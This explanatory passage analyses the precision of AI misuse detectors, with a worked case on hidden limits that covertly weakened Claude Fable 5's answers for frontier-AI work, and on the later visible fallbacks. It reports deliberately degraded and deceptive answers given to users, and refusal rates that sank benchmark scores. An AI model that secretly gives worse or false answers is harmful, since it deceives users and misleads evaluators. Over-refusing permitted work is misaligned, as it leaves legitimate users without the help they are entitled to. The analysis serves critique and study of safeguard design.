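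Successful appeals are useful mainly for finding groups of people the detector misjudges. The operator should record the user's task and language, if it has them, and how long the correction took. It shouldn't assume that users who don't appeal agree with the decision. For example, an innocent developer suspended for seven days may decide that waiting is less trouble than writing to support.

The operator also has to re-estimate the base rate, because attackers adapt. If they learn to reword their requests and the detector's sensitivity drops from 90% to 45%, it flags 45 attackers and 1,000 innocent users. Total flags fall by only 4%, from 1,090 to 1,045, but precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3%.

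The figures would be the same if half of the attackers gave up and the detector still caught 90% of the rest. It would then miss 5 attackers, whereas it would miss 55 if they had all stayed and reworded their requests. The operator can't distinguish these cases using the flagged conversations, but can do so using the testers' attacks if those imitate the new methods.

Operators should decide in advance how low the rule's precision can fall before they suspend it. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away each bad result.

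### Why deceived users don't appeal

Suppose the example service refuses all 1,090 flagged users. If 10% of the 1,000 innocent users appeal and every appeal succeeds, the operator sees 100 successful appeals. If it wrongly assumes that every other flag was correct, it will estimate its precision at 91%.

Now suppose the model gives the same users false answers instead of refusing, and only one innocent user in 1,000 discovers this and appeals. The operator sees one successful appeal and estimates precision at 99.9%, but the true figure is 8.3%, the same as with refusals. Even if the model gave false answers to twice as many innocent users, only two would appeal, so judged by appeals it would still appear fifty times better than it did with refusals.

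Reviewing a random sample avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on users noticing that something went wrong. But reviewers may still have less evidence when the system deceives users than when it refuses them. An analyst who is refused might reply that the malware came from a colleague's laptop and attach the antivirus report. If the assistant deceives the analyst instead, the analyst has no reason to explain any of this.

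An operator that deceives users anyway would have to find and correct its own mistakes. With about 1,090 flags per million conversations, human reviewers could plausibly check every flag within a day. If they found that the assistant had given the malware analyst an invented hiding method, they could write to him the next morning, and he could search his employer's machines again before relying on the first result. They couldn't contact someone who used the service without an account, and a correction would come too late for the nurse who had already given the patient the wrong dose.

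## A worked case: the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

For a few days in June 2026, Anthropic weakened some answers from Claude Fable 5, a model it sold to the general public. It did this when users asked for certain kinds of help with building frontier AI, without telling them. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic disclosed the policy, estimated how often it would apply, defended it, apologised, and replaced it with a downgrade that users were told about.

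### From launch to reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. It promised to tell users whenever one of these safeguards sent a request to the older Opus 4.8. It did not describe a fourth safeguard, which applied to work on frontier AI.

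Anthropic described the hidden limits in Fable 5's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which said the limits would "not be visible to the user". When a limit applied, Fable 5 would still answer instead of handing the request to a different model, but Anthropic would alter the request or the way the model processed it to make the answer less useful.

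Researchers and developers began to protest within hours, according to Goldman. On Wednesday, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. On Thursday, it rewrote the passage in the system card to describe the visible limits and noted the change in a changelog.

Fable 5 also went offline in June, for a different reason. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* reports that the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to withdraw it from all "foreign persons" on national security grounds. Anthropic released it again around the start of July.

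### What the safeguard detected

The safeguard targeted certain types of request. Anthropic gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of a model's training), building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing the specialised chips that AI models run on. Anthropic did not mention judging whether the user was hostile, so a student would presumably have received the same weakened answer as an engineer at a rival company who asked the same question.

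Anthropic's stated aim, however, was to hinder particular people. Its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wrote that it wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The revised *System Card* (2026) adds that Anthropic could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though the company is uncertain how severe this risk is. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that a spokesperson gave a third reason, which was that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips and so erode the lead of the United States and its allies.

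The share of correct flags, or precision, depends on which of these aims a reviewer uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguard flagged 300 requests, of which 240 were about the work it was meant to cover. Of those 240, 60 came from people breaking the terms of service, and 6 of those 60 came from people working for a foreign adversary. Precision would be 80% for the type of request, 20% for breaches of the terms and 2% for adversaries.

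### What can be calculated from 0.03%

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million. It published the estimate on launch day, so the figure was a forecast of public use rather than a count. A flag rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate, so if the estimate was right, the limits affected at most about 0.03% of innocent requests.

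Precision is a different matter. Anthropic published no precision for this safeguard, and the 300 flags could have been all correct or all wrong. An outsider can only work out an upper limit for a given base rate, since a safeguard can't correctly flag more prohibited requests than people send. When the base rate is below the flag rate, the limit is:

highest possible precision = base rate ÷ flag rate

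Suppose, for illustration, that 0.01% of requests were truly prohibited, or 100 in a million. Even if the safeguard caught all 100, the other 200 of its 300 flags were mistakes, so at least two thirds of the flags were wrong. If it caught only 60, four fifths were wrong. If 0.1% of requests were prohibited instead, all 300 flags could have been correct, but the safeguard would have missed at least 700 of the 1,000 prohibited requests.

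Anthropic also expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, 0.1% of them would send 1,000 of every million requests. If all 300 flags fell on those organisations, Anthropic would weaken 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably send far more requests than most customers. If they sent 20 times the average, Anthropic would weaken 1.5% of their answers, which is still 50 times the overall rate. An engineer at one of these organisations who made 50 requests a day would then get at least one weakened answer on about half of days, assuming the flags were independent.

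### Anthropic's reasons for hiding the limits

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company would have to spend time making it robust. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

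Hiding the limits helps avoid false alarms. If a notice shows users which wording failed, the company also has to block the reworded requests they try next, and innocent people send many requests like those. Anthropic's spokesperson warned Goldman that users of the open version might experience more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Whether the hidden version was better for innocent users depends on how much a mistake harmed them under each version. Suppose the hidden safeguard made 300 flags, 100 of them correct, and an open one needed 1,500 flags to catch the same 100 requests. The open version would affect 1,400 innocent requests instead of 200, seven times as many. If an open downgrade wastes ten minutes of an innocent user's time, the hidden version does less harm overall unless a weakened answer wastes more than 70 minutes on average. An engineer who follows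 bad advice about a training run could lose several days before he notices, but he may lose almost no time if the weakened answer is only slightly worse than the normal one.

Concealment may also have worked least well against the organisations that Anthropic most wanted to hinder. A company that trains large models or designs chips constantly measures speed and cost, so it can test Fable 5's suggestion against another model's and keep the better one. The system card also gave such companies reason to be suspicious. A student with one computer has fewer ways to check an answer and may not have read the 319-page system card.

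### The critics' case

Many critics objected mainly to the concealment. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Willison didn't want a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Some developers already had reason to be wary, because earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways they said made it worse.

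Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the limits were as narrow as the company believed. A tester would have needed the same model without the limits, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted configuration, only to vetted partners. Comparing one answer from each version would also have proved little. If the limits reduced the success rate on a coding task from 80% to 60%, a tester would have needed about 80 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

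Ordinary users also faced a base-rate problem, because they had to judge whether a poor answer was deliberate. Suppose Fable 5 answers 10% of requests poorly by mistake, and every deliberately weakened answer is also poor. A million requests would then produce 300 deliberately weakened answers and about 99,970 poor answers caused by mistakes. A user who blamed the safeguard for a poor answer would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

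The suspicion is much more reasonable for someone who works on training systems. If 10,000 of the million requests concern that kind of work and all 300 flags fall among them, these requests produce about 1,270 poor answers, of which 300, or 24%, are deliberate. Because he can't tell which ones are deliberate, he must either check all the answers, including the good ones and the ordinary mistakes, or sometimes rely on advice that Anthropic has made worse on purpose.

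Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained about the limits' effect on people who build AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but a medical researcher who needed help with a large training run had no way to know whether they affected that request.

Some objections would apply even to a safeguard that never made a mistake. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. He thought this would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Making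 the limits visible doesn't answer either objection. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

### How visible the open version is

Under the replacement, Anthropic treats flagged requests about frontier AI the same way as those about cybersecurity and biology. In its web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice naming the model that handled the request. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can then retry it themselves or arrange for another model to answer automatically.

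The notice can be easy to miss in some products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer. People evaluating Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, much as the Codex user had to when OpenAI rerouted his requests.

### Fallbacks in benchmark tests

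Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions, so the biology and chemistry safeguard probably caused more of them than the AI-development safeguard did. The company also ran its tests before the launch, when Anthropic had not yet switched the AI-development safeguard to open fallbacks.

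The share was higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done through a command line. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the 20.9% came from each safeguard.

These testers were measuring a model, not attacking anyone, so all the flags were false positives as judgments about hostility. Many may still have been correct as judgments about content.

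An overall score can hide a large drop in one subject. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, its score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it fell from second place to 94th.

Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

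Testers could separate the two models' work because the system recorded each refusal or switch. With the hidden limits, they would have counted weakened answers as the best Fable 5 could do and attributed low scores on AI engineering to a lack of ability.

### The model's own preference

Anthropic investigates whether its models might have interests that deserve moral consideration, and it examined the hidden limits with this in mind. Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The company monitored the model's behaviour and internal activity for signs of distress, and reports that they were no more common with the launched version of the limits than without any limits.

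Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considers the central ones to have been resolved by launch. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 prefers the open version to the hidden one but still has some concerns about the open version.

This is weak evidence about the model's welfare. Anthropic doesn't explain why Mythos 5 preferred the open version or how consistent the preference was, and the system card also says that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its interviewers not to take its self-reports at face value. The reasoning failures matter for users whatever the answer to the moral question. They suggest that weakening a model while it is working may do more than make its answer slightly worse. If a prototype like this flagged an innocent user, that user could have received a confused answer.

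### Later changes

Anthropic has kept the AI-development safeguard in later models and now lists it openly. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, names four types of classifier that can cause a fallback or a block: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development and distillation.

The classifiers on these models check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so they can react to something the user never typed. An office worker who uploads a report on chip design and asks for a summary could set off the AI-development classifier, although he has no interest in building chips.

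The company is also starting to consider "account trust signals", which means it judges the person more directly than the original safeguard did. A long history of ordinary work is harder to fake than an explanation, but new customers have no such history, and someone who steals an API key may inherit the trust its owner has built up.

The reductions in false positives that Anthropic reported in August and September concern its biology and cyber safeguards. There seems to be no published false-positive rate or precision for the AI-development classifier on any model up to December 2026. The only public figure is the 0.03% estimate, which describes the hidden version that Anthropic withdrew.
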